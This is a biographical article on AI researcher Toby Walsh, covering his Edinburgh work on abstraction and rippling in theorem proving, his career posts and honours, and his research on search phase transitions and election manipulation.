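# Toby Walsh's career in artificial intelligence, from Edinburgh to UNSW Sydney

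## What did Walsh study in Edinburgh, and what did his thesis propose?

Toby Walsh (born 1964) is a British computer scientist. He is Scientia Professor of Artificial Intelligence at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales) and Chief Scientist of its AI Institute. He first worked on programs that prove mathematical theorems, and later on hard problems of search, voting and allocation. He has also become a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

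### From Cambridge to the DReaM group

Walsh was programming long before he trained in AI. The earliest entries in the publication list on his web page, *Toby Walsh*, are a Formula One program in the magazine *Practical Computing* in 1980 and a graph plotter for the UK101, a home computer, in the magazine *Practical Electronics* in January 1981, when he was sixteen. He won an open scholarship to Cambridge in 1983 and studied mathematics and theoretical physics there. In 1986 he moved to Edinburgh for a master's course in AI for graduates of other subjects. Walsh (2020) recalls in *Adventures in Mathematical Reasoning*, a short memoir of those years, that he had long dreamed of working in the field.

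Walsh then did a PhD under Alan Bundy, who had arrived in Edinburgh in 1971 and built up the DReaM group there. The name is short for Discovery and Reasoning in Mathematics, as Bundy explained to the British AI society AISB in *The History of the DReaM Group* (2021). Fausto Giunchiglia, one of Bundy's postdoctoral researchers, became Walsh's second supervisor and worked closely with him for the next decade. Apart from research visits to Nancy and Trento, Walsh stayed in Edinburgh for most of the next dozen years.

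The group worked on automated theorem proving, which means getting a computer to find proofs of mathematical or logical statements. A proof starts from axioms and reaches the theorem by rules of inference, each of which permits one small step. Finding a proof is much harder than checking a finished one, which is mechanical, because at every point many rules apply and most of the steps they permit lead nowhere. With ten possible steps at each point, there are 10²⁰ candidate proofs of twenty steps. Computer scientists call the exploration of these possibilities search, and nearly everything Walsh did in Edinburgh was an attempt to control it.

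Theorists call a search problem NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true/false values makes a logical formula true. A formula with 50 variables has 2⁵⁰ possible assignments. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so many instances that arise in practice may still be easy. Theorem proving in first-order logic, the usual logic of mathematics with its "for all" and "there exists", is harder still, because no program can decide for every formula whether it is a theorem.

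### The theory of abstraction

Walsh's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction* (Walsh, 1990), dealt with one general remedy, abstraction. The Edinburgh department's published summary describes this as mapping a problem onto a simpler version, solving that, and using the solution to guide the search for a solution to the original. *A theory of abstraction* (Giunchiglia and Walsh, 1992), the long journal paper that grew out of the same work, gives an everyday example. Someone travelling from Trento to Edinburgh will plan the flights from Milan to London and from London to Edinburgh, and only later think about how to get to Milan airport. The department's record, Walsh's own list and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Toby Walsh* date the thesis 1990, but the references of his memoir have 1991, and the discrepancy remains unsettled.

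AI programs had simplified problems in this way for decades. The best-known was ABSTRIPS, a 1974 planning program, which left out the less important preconditions of an action. To go through a door, a robot has to be at the door and the door has to be open. In the simplified problem, the robot only has to be at the door, and ABSTRIPS dealt with opening it after outlining a plan. The field had no account of why such simplifications worked when they did. Bundy, Giunchiglia and Walsh (1990) complained in *Building Abstractions* that researchers mostly built them by hand. Without a theory, it was very hard to work out automatically which details to drop.

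In the theory, a formal system Σ consists of a language Λ (the set of all properly formed formulas), a set of axioms Ω and a set of inference rules Δ. An abstraction f : Σ₁ ⇒ Σ₂ is a pair of formal systems together with a function that maps formulas of Λ₁ to formulas of Λ₂. The function must be total, so that every formula has a translation, and computable, so that a machine can do the translating. Σ₁ is called the "ground" space, where the original problem is stated, and Σ₂ the "abstract" space.

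So far this is a very weak notion, since the abstract formulas may have nothing useful to do with the ground ones. Giunchiglia and Walsh therefore sorted abstractions by what happens to theorems. They used three classes, whose names abbreviate "theorem constant", "theorem decreasing" and "theorem increasing":

| Class | Condition, for every formula φ | If f(φ) is a theorem | If f(φ) is not a theorem |
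|---|---|---|---|
| TC | φ is a theorem exactly when f(φ) is | φ is a theorem | φ is not a theorem |
| TD | if f(φ) is a theorem, so is φ | φ is a theorem | φ is probably not a theorem |
| TI | if φ is a theorem, so is f(φ) | φ is probably a theorem | φ is not a theorem |

Deleting an axiom gives a simple TD abstraction, and adding one gives a simple TI abstraction. The "probably" entries hold only if the mapping doesn't lose too much information.

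TC abstractions are usually too strong to help, though they look ideal. If no program can decide what is a theorem in the ground space, none can do so in the abstract space either, because a program could otherwise decide each ground formula by translating it. Any theorem found with a TD abstraction is also a theorem in the ground space, but some ground theorems are lost, and Giunchiglia and Walsh saw no reason to give up completeness in this uncontrolled way. That leaves TI abstractions, the class into which most earlier systems turned out to fall. With these, a program can use an abstract proof as an outline and try to fill in the missing steps, though the outline may not lead to a ground proof. If an abstract formula is not a theorem, the corresponding ground formula is not one either, so a prover can safely discard that goal, as an early geometry prover by Herbert Gelernter had done.

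The drawback of TI is that the abstract space may be inconsistent. Suppose a ground theory has the single axiom P(a) ∧ ¬P(b), meaning that a has the property P and b does not. If a and b are blocks and P means "is on the table", this is perfectly possible. But if we simplify by dropping the arguments, P(a) and P(b) both become P, and the axiom becomes the contradiction P ∧ ¬P. The theory was consistent only because it specified which block was meant, a detail that looked irrelevant. Merging two predicates can cause the same problem. P(a) ∧ ¬Q(a) is consistent, but becomes a contradiction if P and Q are both replaced by R. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so every abstract formula becomes a theorem and the abstract space no longer filters out anything.

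Giunchiglia and Walsh (1993) proved in *The Inevitability of Inconsistent Abstract Spaces*, a report of June 1990 that appeared in a journal three years later, that under very weak conditions even a cleverer abstraction could not avoid this problem. They had already sketched the core of the argument in a 1989 conference paper, *Abstract Theorem Proving*. If an abstraction loses information, there is some formula φ that can be added to the ground axioms without contradiction, although adding f(φ) to the abstract axioms produces one. In the example above, φ is P(a) ∧ ¬P(b). A user can therefore break the abstraction by choosing φ as an axiom. Since a general-purpose prover has to accept whatever axioms its user supplies, nobody can guarantee in advance that its abstract space will be consistent.

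Researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. Nils Nilsson had written in his textbook that a contradictory description of the world might arise but would cause no trouble. Josh Tenenberg, who studied the same problem, objected that after a contradiction nothing constrains the choice of actions. Giunchiglia and Walsh partly agreed with Nilsson, since testing for consistency is undecidable in general and many abstract proofs never use the contradiction. But an abstract proof that does use it can never be translated back into a ground proof, and a prover that keeps producing such proofs may be slower than one that uses no abstraction. They recommended deciding case by case, while the program runs, whether to worry about contradictions. That seems right, though it leaves the difficulty to the programmer.

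The summary of the thesis also promises ways of building abstractions automatically, and *Building Abstractions* shows what this meant for ABSTRIPS. That program ranked preconditions by "criticality", a measure of how hard each is to achieve, and needed a partial ranking from its user to begin with. Bundy and his two co-authors computed the ranking instead. Every predicate starts with the same value, 1, and its value falls as the program discovers more ways to bring it about. If Cₙ is the difficulty of finding a proof of depth up to n, and Dₙ that of finding one of depth exactly n, the two combine like electrical resistors in parallel:

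1/Cₙ = 1/Cₙ₋₁ + 1/Dₙ

Bundy and colleagues tried the method on a classic puzzle in which a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb up to reach them. No action can make an object movable, so "movable" stays at 1. One action, climbing, puts the monkey on something, so "on" drops to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Three rules lead to the conclusion that something is at a place, so "at" drops to 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The values settled by the third round, and they got almost the same order as ABSTRIPS had with human help.

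The 1992 journal paper, at 67 pages, is the fullest statement of the theory. It reanalyses many earlier systems from planning, theorem proving and common-sense reasoning as instances of one definition. It also extends the classes to provers that work by refutation (they add the negation of the goal and look for a contradiction), and suggests using ordered hierarchies of abstractions to cope with inconsistent spaces. Much of this programme is already in the thesis summary. The aim missing from both that summary and the abstract of Giunchiglia and Walsh's December 1990 draft is an "abstract proof checker", in which a person builds the outline of a proof in the abstract space and then restores the details while the computer verifies each step.

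The practical reason for putting a person in charge was that abstraction did not reliably save work. The formal definitions do not cover simplicity, which abstraction is supposed to deliver, and Giunchiglia and Walsh reported savings in many cases but not all in their own experiments. David Plaisted, whose work on abstraction in theorem proving came closest to theirs, had found the performance usually disappointing. The theory succeeded as a way of sorting and comparing systems, but it did not show that abstraction makes a prover faster, as Giunchiglia and Walsh openly acknowledged.

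### Rippling

Walsh's other Edinburgh work started with a narrower kind of proof, induction, which mathematicians use to show that something holds for every number or every list. They prove it for the smallest case, then show that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. Robert Boyer and J Moore had written an induction prover, NQTHM, whose methods worked well but were hard to explain. In the late 1980s Bundy's group set out to reconstruct those methods on clean principles and developed rippling, which guides an inductive proof by marking the differences between the goal and the induction hypothesis and moving them out of the way.

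Walsh's own example is the statement that appending the empty list to a list leaves the list unchanged. Write nil for the empty list and (cons e x) for the list x with an element e put in front. The case of the empty list is immediate. For the next case one may assume the hypothesis

`append x nil = x`

and has to prove the conclusion

`append (cons e x) nil = cons e x`

Rippling first marks the differences. Below, angle brackets enclose a "wavefront", the extra material in the conclusion, and braces enclose a "wavehole", the part inside it that the hypothesis also contains:

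`append ⟨cons e {x}⟩ nil = ⟨cons e {x}⟩`

Delete what stands inside the angle brackets but outside the braces and the hypothesis reappears. This remainder is the "skeleton". The prover now needs a rule that moves wavefronts and leaves the skeleton alone, and the definition of append supplies one, once it carries marks of its own:

`append ⟨cons a {b}⟩ c ⇒ ⟨cons a {append b c}⟩`

Applied to the left-hand side of the conclusion, the rule pushes the wavefront outwards:

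`⟨cons e {append x nil}⟩ = ⟨cons e {x}⟩`

The wavehole now contains the whole expression `append x nil`, so the prover can use the hypothesis to replace it with x, a step the group called fertilisation. Both sides are then `cons e x`, which completes the proof. The marks have reduced many possible rewriting steps to very few, because the prover ignores any step that would change the skeleton.

By the early 1990s, the method had two problems. Marks could become ill-formed partway through a proof, and there was no principled way to add them at the start. Walsh and David Basin, then Bundy's newest postdoctoral researcher, worked on both. For the ill-formed marks, they wrote a calculus of annotated rewriting and proved that it has four properties. Well-formedness means that a properly marked term stays properly marked after any rewriting step. Skeleton preservation means that the step leaves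 the skeleton unchanged. Correctness means that erasing all the marks leaves a valid proof in the original logic, so the marks guide the search but don't affect whether the proof is valid. Termination means that, given a suitable measure on marked terms, rippling always stops.

To find the marks, they generalised two standard operations on formulas, matching and unification. In ordinary matching, a program checks whether filling in variables makes a pattern and a target identical. Basin and Walsh (1992), in *Difference Matching*, also allowed the program to hide parts of the target in wavefronts. This is how it would find the marks on `append (cons e x) nil` above. Finding one such match takes time proportional to the size of the target, but there can be exponentially many matches. Difference unification, which followed in 1993, hides structure in both terms at once. Rippling needs it to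 mark the two sides of a rule. By 1992, Basin had moved to the Max Planck Institute in Saarbrücken, and Walsh held a postdoctoral fellowship in Edinburgh.

This second operation, difference unification, is NP-hard, even if wavefronts may appear in only one of the terms. Basin and Walsh proved this by translating satisfiability into difference unification, turning a formula with m clauses into a pair of functions with m arguments each. More than 25 years later, Walsh was dissatisfied with having stopped there, because functions with so many arguments are rare in practice and difference unification had not been especially slow. He conjectured, without proof, that if the number of arguments has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

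Rippling also worked away from induction, which surprised Walsh. He had chosen the summing of series as a test, for instance finding a closed formula for

Σ (i + 1)xⁱ, with i running from 0 to n.

Each term is the derivative of xⁱ⁺¹, so the program rewrites the sum as a sum of derivatives. This resembles a known result, Σ xⁱ = (xⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(x − 1), and difference matching marks the differences, which are the derivative sign and the "+1" in the exponent. Rippling then moves the derivative outside the sum, splits xⁱ⁺¹ into x · xⁱ and moves the factor x outside the sum too, leaving the known sum. Substituting its value gives the derivative of x(xⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(x − 1), which is routine to calculate.

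He put failure to use too. Some proof attempts never end, because each step produces a slightly larger version of the same goal. Walsh's "divergence critic" detected this by difference matching and proposed a lemma that would let the proof go through. When a prover got stuck on the claim that reversing a list twice gives the list back, the critic proposed

`rev (append X (cons Y nil)) = cons Y (rev X)`

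In words, the missing rule was that if Y is at the end of a list, it is at the front of the reversed list. In the memoir, Walsh says automated mathematics still makes too little use of failure, and adds that he spends most of his own time as a mathematician failing to prove things.

### Left-first search and a patent

A search method that came out of the work on difference unification attracted more attention than difference unification itself. Two terms can usually be marked in several ways, and the best way uses the fewest marks. To find it, Basin and Walsh arranged the possibilities in a tree, where a left branch adds a mark and a right branch matches the terms as they stand. Their "left-first search" visited the ends of the branches in order of the number of left turns needed to reach them. In a tree three levels deep, it starts with the end reached by three right turns, then visits the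 three ends with one left turn, the three with two, and finally the one with three. Walsh presented the method in 1993 at IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on AI.

At the same conference two years later, Walsh listened to a talk on "limited discrepancy search", a new method by William Harvey and Matthew Ginsberg. One slide, showing the order in which the method visited the ends of the branches, looked identical to one he remembered making in 1993. He asked what the difference was. A colleague named it the "question from hell" because, unknown to Walsh, a patent application for the method was under way. Lawyers had to rewrite the application at some expense, Walsh was asked to be an expert witness in a dispute over the patent, and Harvey and Ginsberg thought him a troublemaker. Walsh insists that he only wanted to understand, and the story rests on his recollection alone.

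Left-first search and Harvey and Ginsberg's later method visited the tree in the same order but used memory differently. Left-first search stored its tree in memory, which was reasonable because difference unification produces small trees. Harvey and Ginsberg had much larger ones in mind. A tree with twenty levels of two-way choices has more than a million ends, and the number doubles with every further level. Instead of storing the tree, their method repeatedly returned to the root and recomputed each path. This takes more time, but only by a constant factor in the long run, and it let the method handle problems on which left-first search would have run out of space.

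### The HR program

From 1996 Walsh helped Bundy supervise a PhD student, Simon Colton, who wanted a computer to invent mathematics as well as prove it. Douglas Lenat had tried this with a program called AM. Colton named his program HR, after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. His Edinburgh thesis, *Automated theory formation in pure mathematics* (2001), described how HR formed new concepts from old ones using seven general production rules, made conjectures about them, tried to settle the conjectures, and repeated the process.

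Walsh advised Colton to stay away from number theory, arguing that people had studied it for thousands of years and that a program had a better chance of finding something new in a little-explored area of algebra, such as the theory of Moufang loops. Colton ignored this advice, and HR made several discoveries in number theory. Walsh also persuaded a reluctant Colton to submit an update on his work to AAAI-2000, the American national conference on AI. The paper, "Automatic invention of integer sequences", by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, won the conference's best paper award.

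## Which posts, editorships and honours has he held since?

When Colton, Bundy and Walsh won their AAAI prize in 2000, Walsh had left Edinburgh and was working at the University of York. This was the fourth of five short research posts he held between 1993 and 2004, in France, Italy, Scotland, England and Ireland. He then moved to Sydney, where he still works.

### From Nancy to Sydney

The dates up to 2004 come from Walsh's *Curriculum Vitae*, which he last updated around 2008. Most of the later dates come from his entry in the Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation, *Walsh, Toby (1964 – )*, and from his web page.

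| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1994 | Marie Curie postdoctoral fellow | INRIA-Lorraine in Nancy, a branch of France's national computing research institute |
| 1994–1996 | Marie Curie postdoctoral fellow | University of Genoa and IRST, a research institute in Trento |
| 1996–1999 | Research fellow | Department of Computer Science, University of Strathclyde, Glasgow |
| 1999–2002 | Advanced research fellow | Department of Computer Science, University of York |
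| 2002–2004 | Research professor | Cork Constraint Computation Centre, University College Cork |
| 2004–2015 | Researcher, later research group leader | NICTA, Australia's national centre for information technology research |
| from 2004 | Professor (Scientia Professor since the end of 2016) | School of Computer Science and Engineering, UNSW Sydney |
| from 2015 | Research group leader, now adjunct fellow | Data61, the part of the national science agency CSIRO that succeeded NICTA |
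| by 2024 | Chief Scientist | UNSW.ai, the university's AI institute |

Walsh spent about three years in Nancy and Trento on two successive fellowships under Marie Curie, a European scheme that pays researchers to work in another country. The Glasgow post he leaves unnamed in his memoir was at Strathclyde. *The Constrainedness of Arc Consistency*, a 1997 conference paper by Gent, MacIntyre and three others, the last of them Walsh, gives their address as the APES Research Group in Strathclyde's computer science department. Walsh still lived in Edinburgh at the time, where he often visited Bundy's group and, from 1997, also held an honorary fellowship at the university.

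The centre in Cork specialised in constraint programming, in which the user states the conditions a solution must meet and a general solver searches for one. By then this field had largely replaced theorem proving as Walsh's main subject.

His grants help to date these moves, though they show when he arrived more reliably than when he left. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave him a £250,000 fellowship for 1999 to 2004, but he left York in 2002. Science Foundation Ireland's €1.5 million grant ran from 2002 to 2007, but he was in Cork for only two years. The Australian Research Council (ARC) grant of A$250,000 that starts in 2004 was not by itself the reason he moved to Sydney, since he lists himself on it as a collaborator, not the principal investigator.

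Walsh already knew Australia. He had been a visiting fellow at the Australian National University in Canberra in January 1999, and he went back every December from 2000. On each visit up to 2003, he also taught at the university's summer school in logic.

His main employer in Sydney was at first NICTA. *AI @ NICTA*, a survey Walsh wrote with Barnes, Baumgartner and other colleagues, described it as an independent, not-for-profit company that did research, commercialised the results and trained PhD students. It was the largest organisation in Australia devoted to research in information and communications technology. UNSW made him a conjoint professor, a title for people whose main post is elsewhere, and he worked at NICTA's laboratories in Kensington, the Sydney suburb where UNSW has its main campus. He was also an external professor at Uppsala University from 2004, which is why Sweden appears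 among the countries in his biographies.

Some biographies call Walsh a former Scientific Director of NICTA, but this is unconfirmed, and his own descriptions from the period do not support it. He described himself as a "researcher" at NICTA in his CV of about 2008, and as a research group leader both on a home page written in or after 2011 and in his author note for the magazine *American Scientist*. He may have held the directorship briefly at some other point.

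He kept many of his collaborators through these moves. His CV lists ten PhD students he supervised or co-supervised from 1992 onwards, including Colton. Three of the others, Kostas Stergiou, Emmanuel Hebrard and Nina Narodytska, co-authored a journal paper with him in 2023.

Walsh led the Algorithmic Decision Theory group at Data61 from August 2015. His own web page, which he was still updating in August 2026, lists him as an adjunct fellow there, but official biographies are out of date. UNSW's staff page, *Scientia Professor Toby Walsh*, still lists him as a research group leader at Data61, and in *UNSW academics elected Fellows of the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences*, Templeton (2024) wrote in October 2024 that he led the group. His profile at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, lists him as an adjunct at Queensland University of Technology and a member of the scientific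 advisory committee for Canada's national AI strategy.

UNSW.ai is now his most prominent affiliation. It was holding public events with him by March 2024, and he was its Chief Scientist by October of that year. He holds this post in addition to his chair in the computer science school.

### The Scientia chair and the large grants

In December 2016, UNSW named Walsh as one of sixteen new Scientia Professors, a title it gives to leading professors for their research, in addition to their existing chairs. EOAS dates his tenure from 2017 to 2022, but he still holds the title. Templeton used it in 2024, and it is on his web page today.

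In 2020 he won an Australian Laureate Fellowship, a five-year research award from the ARC, a government funding body. The scheme pays senior academics to lead a research programme. The education minister announced that year's awards on 6 July, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Academy Fellows awarded with Australian Laureate Fellowships*. UNSW's *CSE academic awarded Australian Laureate Fellowship* (2020) reports that the university won five of the 14 fellowships awarded nationwide across all subjects.

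Walsh's project is about how to build AI systems that people can trust. The Australian Research Council's *2020 Laureate Profile* says this means making them fair, explainable, auditable, verifiable and protective of privacy, and says the project will produce policy recommendations as well as technical tools. People are handing over to machines decisions such as who gets welfare, who makes a job shortlist and how farmers divide up water rights (UNSW, 2020).

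The ARC and UNSW both put the award at A$3,137,608, but Walsh gives A$6 million on his web page. UNSW or other backers may have added the remaining A$2.9 million or so. When Jie Lu of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) won the same fellowship a little earlier, the ARC paid A$3.3 million and her university added A$2.3 million, according to UTS's *Making Australia a global leader in AI technologies and apps* (2020). Extra funding for Walsh is unconfirmed, so A$3.1 million is the safer figure for the fellowship itself.

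In 2016 Walsh received his other large grant, a €2.5 million Advanced grant from the European Research Council for a project called AMPLify. The council awards Advanced grants to established researchers for work at a host institution in Europe, which is presumably why he became a guest professor at the Technical University of Berlin the same year. He acknowledged AMPLify's support in the memoir of his Edinburgh years.

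Between 2010 and 2015, Walsh received three grants worth a total of A$1.12 million from AOARD, the office through which the US Air Force funds research in Asia and the Pacific.

### Journals, handbooks and conferences

Walsh was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) in 2007 and 2008. The journal started in 1993, was free to read online from the beginning, and was run by volunteers. According to the history on JAIR's website, an associate editor-in-chief at that time helped to run the journal and then took over for two years. Walsh had held that post under his predecessor, Moshe Tennenholtz, according to the list of editors in JAIR's *Volume 24 MastHead*.

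Edith Elkind, one of the present editors, describes the job in Northwestern Engineering's *Elkind Reflects on Her Role as JAIR Editor-in-Chief*. She handles five to seven new papers a week, and either rejects each one immediately or passes it to an associate editor. She also recruits associate editors, settles disputes, manages the committee for a best paper award and answers authors' questions. The work takes her about five hours a week on top of her university job. JAIR now needs three editors-in-chief because submissions have grown, so Walsh's weekly load may have been different, but the main duties were presumably the same. Walsh still edits the journal's AI and Society track.

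His dates at *AI Communications*, the other journal he ran, are less certain. Georg Gottlob was its editor-in-chief until 2005, according to TU Wien's *Editor of Journals*, and Walsh's CV of about 2008 lists his own editorship as "retired". If Walsh took over directly from Gottlob, his term fell between those years. He has since become an associate editor of the *Journal of the ACM*, a leading computer science journal.

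He also co-edited two standard reference works, both made up of survey chapters by specialists. He edited the *Handbook of Constraint Programming* (2006) with Francesca Rossi and Peter van Beek. He edited the *Handbook of Satisfiability* (2009), on the true/false problem described earlier, with Armin Biere, Marijn Heule and Hans van Maaren, and the four published a second edition in 2021.

Conferences matter more in AI than in most sciences because researchers publish much of their best work in the proceedings. A programme chair oversees the choice of papers and so has influence comparable to a journal editor's. In 2011 Walsh was programme chair of IJCAI, the international conference where he had once presented left-first search. He also held this role at the main constraint programming conference in 2001, at a conference on algorithmic decision theory in 2015, and in 2020 at AIES, a conference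 on AI, ethics and society.

He chaired conferences on automated reasoning in 2004, satisfiability in 2005 and 2017, and constraint programming in 2008. He was local chair of IJCAI in 2017, and UNSW (2020) described him as its longest-serving trustee. He has sat on the executive council of AAAI, the US-based AI association, and was secretary of the Association for Constraint Programming.

### Fellowships and prizes

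Most of Walsh's honours are fellowships, titles that learned societies give to people they consider distinguished in their field. The table leaves out prizes for single papers. Its last column summarises the awarding body's reason for choosing Walsh or, if the body gave none, the award's general purpose. The reason for the ACM fellowship comes from UNSW's *2020 ACM Fellow* (2021), and the reason for the AAAS fellowship comes from CSIRO, his other employer.

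| Year | Body | Honour | Reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | European Association for AI (EurAI) | Fellow | Sustained contributions to AI |
| 2008 | Association for the Advancement of AI (AAAI) | Fellow | Automated deduction, constraint programming and service to the AI community |
| 2014 | Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, Germany | Humboldt Research Award | A researcher's work as a whole |
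| 2015 | Association for Constraint Programming | Research Excellence Award | Influence on constraint programming |
| 2016 | Australian Academy of Science | Fellow | AI, constraint programming and computational social choice |
| 2016 | New South Wales government | Premier's Prize | Excellence in engineering and information technology |
| 2020 | American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | Fellow | Automated deduction, constraint programming and fairness in AI |
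| 2020 | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Fellow | Outstanding contributions to AI |
| 2020 | IJCAI | Donald E. Walker Distinguished Service Award | Contributions and extensive service to AI |
| 2022 | Royal Society of New South Wales | Fellow | Distinction in one's field |
| 2023 | Australian Museum | Eureka Prize | Promoting public understanding of science |
| 2024 | Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) | Fellow | Computer science, and advocacy of guardrails for AI |

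Walsh took up computational social choice after constraint programming. The Australian Academy of Science, in its entry, describes the field as the study of voting and allocation rules with the tools of computer science.

The reasons given for his honours have changed with his work. In 2008 AAAI cited automated deduction, which he had learned in Edinburgh, and constraint programming, and praised his "extraordinary service to the AI community". In 2020 the AAAS cited the same two fields and fairness in AI. ATSE (2024) elected him partly for his advocacy of guardrails to make sure that AI improves people's lives, and its profile, *Scientia Professor Toby Walsh*, commends his ability to explain complex ideas to policymakers, industry and the public. The Eureka Prize was also for communication, not research.

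According to AIhub's *Congratulations to the IJCAI2020 award winners* (2021), IJCAI's trustees set up the Walker award in 1979 for senior scientists who have contributed to the field and served it during their careers. Walsh's editorships and conference offices are the kind of service it is meant to reward. The conference's statement on him, also published in AI4Europe's *Congratulations IJCAI2020 award winners*, mentions his "substantial contributions" before his service.

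UNSW's *Extraordinary intelligence work rewarded* (2008) called him the first Australian in a decade to become an AAAI fellow, but his CV from about the same time gives his nationality as British. The 2022 date for his election as a fellow of the Royal Society of New South Wales comes from his own list. The society's *Society Fellows elected as 2024 ATSE Fellows* (2024) confirms that he is a fellow but does not give the year of his election.

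In January 2018, the US-based Arms Control Association also announced him as a runner-up for its person of the year, for his campaign against autonomous weapons. He won another prize for an individual paper at AAAI's conference in 2011.

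## What is his research known for?

In the early 1990s Walsh's interest shifted from proving theorems to search in general, including which search problems are hard in practice. He and Ian Gent, a colleague from Edinburgh, began running large experiments on random problems. Walsh later used the same approach to test how hard it is to manipulate an election. Much of his recent research is about rules for sharing things fairly.

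### Where the hard problems lie

The formula in a satisfiability problem is usually a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the true/false values must make at least one entry in every clause true. Constraint programming generalises this. A variable may have any number of possible values, such as the time slots for an exam, and a constraint may rule out any combination of values for different variables, such as the same slot for two exams that share a student.

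The Davis–Putnam procedure, a standard solver for satisfiability, picks a value for one variable, simplifies the formula and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries the other value.

Researchers often test solvers on random formulas. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three variables picked at random, each negated with probability 1/2. When there are few clauses per variable, nearly every formula has a solution and the solver soon finds one. Hardly any formula has a solution when there are many, and the solver quickly finds a contradiction. The change between the two, called the phase transition, happens in a narrow range around 4.25 clauses per variable, where typical formulas are hardest. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) offered their results on such formulas as a benchmark for solvers.

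Gent and Walsh (1994) showed in *Easy problems are sometimes hard* that this easy-hard-easy pattern holds for typical formulas but can be badly wrong for the worst ones. They generated most of their formulas by a different method, which earlier researchers thought produced easy problems. Every variable and every negated variable enters a clause with the same small probability, so clauses vary in length. They discarded clauses with fewer than two entries, which left an average of about 3.6 entries per clause. For each ratio of clauses to variables from 0.2 to 6.0, in steps of 0.2, they ran the solver on 1,000 formulas and counted the search-tree branches it explored.

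With 100 variables, the median peaked at only 9 branches, at 4.0 clauses per variable, near the phase transition. But the worst cases were elsewhere, among formulas that nearly all have solutions:

| Variables | Worst case where the median peaks | Worst case at 2.6 clauses per variable | Formulas with a solution at 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 623 branches | 9,471 branches | 99.4% |
| 150 | 8,982 branches | 981,018 branches | 99.7% |
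| 250 (better guessing rule, 5,000 formulas per ratio) | 576 branches | 907,614 branches | 99.66% |

A simpler version of the solver needed more than 350 million branches, about a week of computing, for a single formula with 100 variables. That was considerably more than it needed in total for a thousand formulas of the same size from the hard region of random 3-SAT.

The formula that took a week had a solution, but the solver's first guess was wrong, and it spent all but one of its branches proving that the guess couldn't lead to a solution. When there are few constraints, a contradiction may appear only after many more guesses. Gent and Walsh then shuffled the clauses and renamed the variables, which changes the order of the guesses but not the problem. In more than half of the shuffled versions, the solver found a solution on its first branch. There was also a proof, only two branches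 long, that the original guess was wrong. Much of the difficulty therefore came from bad luck in the order of search.

Such cases were much rarer in random 3-SAT, and a sample smaller than the 100,000 formulas generated per ratio would probably have missed them. With 50 variables, the hardest formula at 2.0 clauses per variable needed 98,996 branches, while the hardest at 4.5 needed 1,238. Every formula generated at 2.0 had a solution. *The satisfiability constraint gap* (Gent and Walsh, 1996) reported the same region of very variable difficulty in several other classes of random formula.

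### A measure of constrainedness

The number of clauses per variable is meaningless for a problem without clauses, and researchers had been using a different measure for each kind of problem. Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (1996), in *The Constrainedness of Search*, replaced these with a single one, κ (kappa):

κ = 1 − log₂⟨Sol⟩ / N

Here ⟨Sol⟩ is the expected number of solutions of a problem drawn from the class, and N is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible assignments. If every assignment is a solution, κ is 0. If the expected number of solutions is one, κ is 1, which is roughly where they predicted the phase transition.

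Random 3-SAT is easy to work out. There are eight ways to set the three variables in a clause, and only one of them makes the clause false. Any given assignment therefore satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. With n variables and l clauses there are 2ⁿ assignments, so N = n and

⟨Sol⟩ = 2ⁿ × (7/8)ˡ

κ = −log₂(7/8) × l/n ≈ 0.193 × l/n

Gent and colleagues put the transition at 4.24 clauses per variable, which gives κ ≈ 0.82. This is below 1 because a minority of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions, which raises the average number of solutions. At this ratio, a formula with 100 variables has over 300,000 solutions on average, yet only about half of the formulas have any.

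The transition came at similar values in quite different problems. It was at 0.84 for colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, and at 0.96 for dividing a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Gent and colleagues also tried κ on a new case, a version of the travelling salesman problem in which the task is to decide whether a tour of all the cities can be kept below a given length. They generated 1,000 problems for each of several sizes from 6 to 48 cities and found a transition at 0.75. The estimate fails for some problems, such as job-shop scheduling, where jobs compete for machines. The transition there is at about 0.2, probably because the calculation assumes independent constraints, and these are far from independent.

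κ can also guide a solver, which picks its next variable so as to leave the least constrained problem behind. On random problems with 20 variables and ten values each, this took less search than the usual rule of picking the variable with the fewest values left. Computing κ at every step is slow, though, so a solver may not finish any sooner. Its greater use was in explaining why existing rules of thumb work, since several of them turned out to be cheap approximations to minimising κ. For a single real problem, κ is harder to interpret. It describes a class of problems, and nobody may know which class a real timetable belongs to.

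### Manipulating elections

Voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, for instance by ranking a tolerable candidate above a favourite who has no chance. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, most voting rules can be manipulated this way in at least some situations. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that a successful lie might be too hard to compute, even where one exists. Theorists later proved that various voting rules are NP-hard to manipulate. But NP-hardness is about the worst case, and by 2008 several theoretical results suggested that most elections might be easy to manipulate, a possibility Walsh tested by experiment.

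*Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) begins with the veto rule, under which each voter vetoes one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. If votes carry different weights, manipulating this rule is NP-hard for a coalition, even with three candidates. Suppose the coalition wants C to win, and the other voters have cast vetoes with a total weight of 4 against A, 7 against B and 10 against C. The coalition needs to add at least 6 to A and 3 to B (Walsh assumed that ties are broken in its favour). If its members have weights 4, 3 and 2, it can do so, because 4 + 2 = 6. If they have weights 5, 2 and 2, it can't, although the total is the same. With many members, the search for a split that works can be very long.

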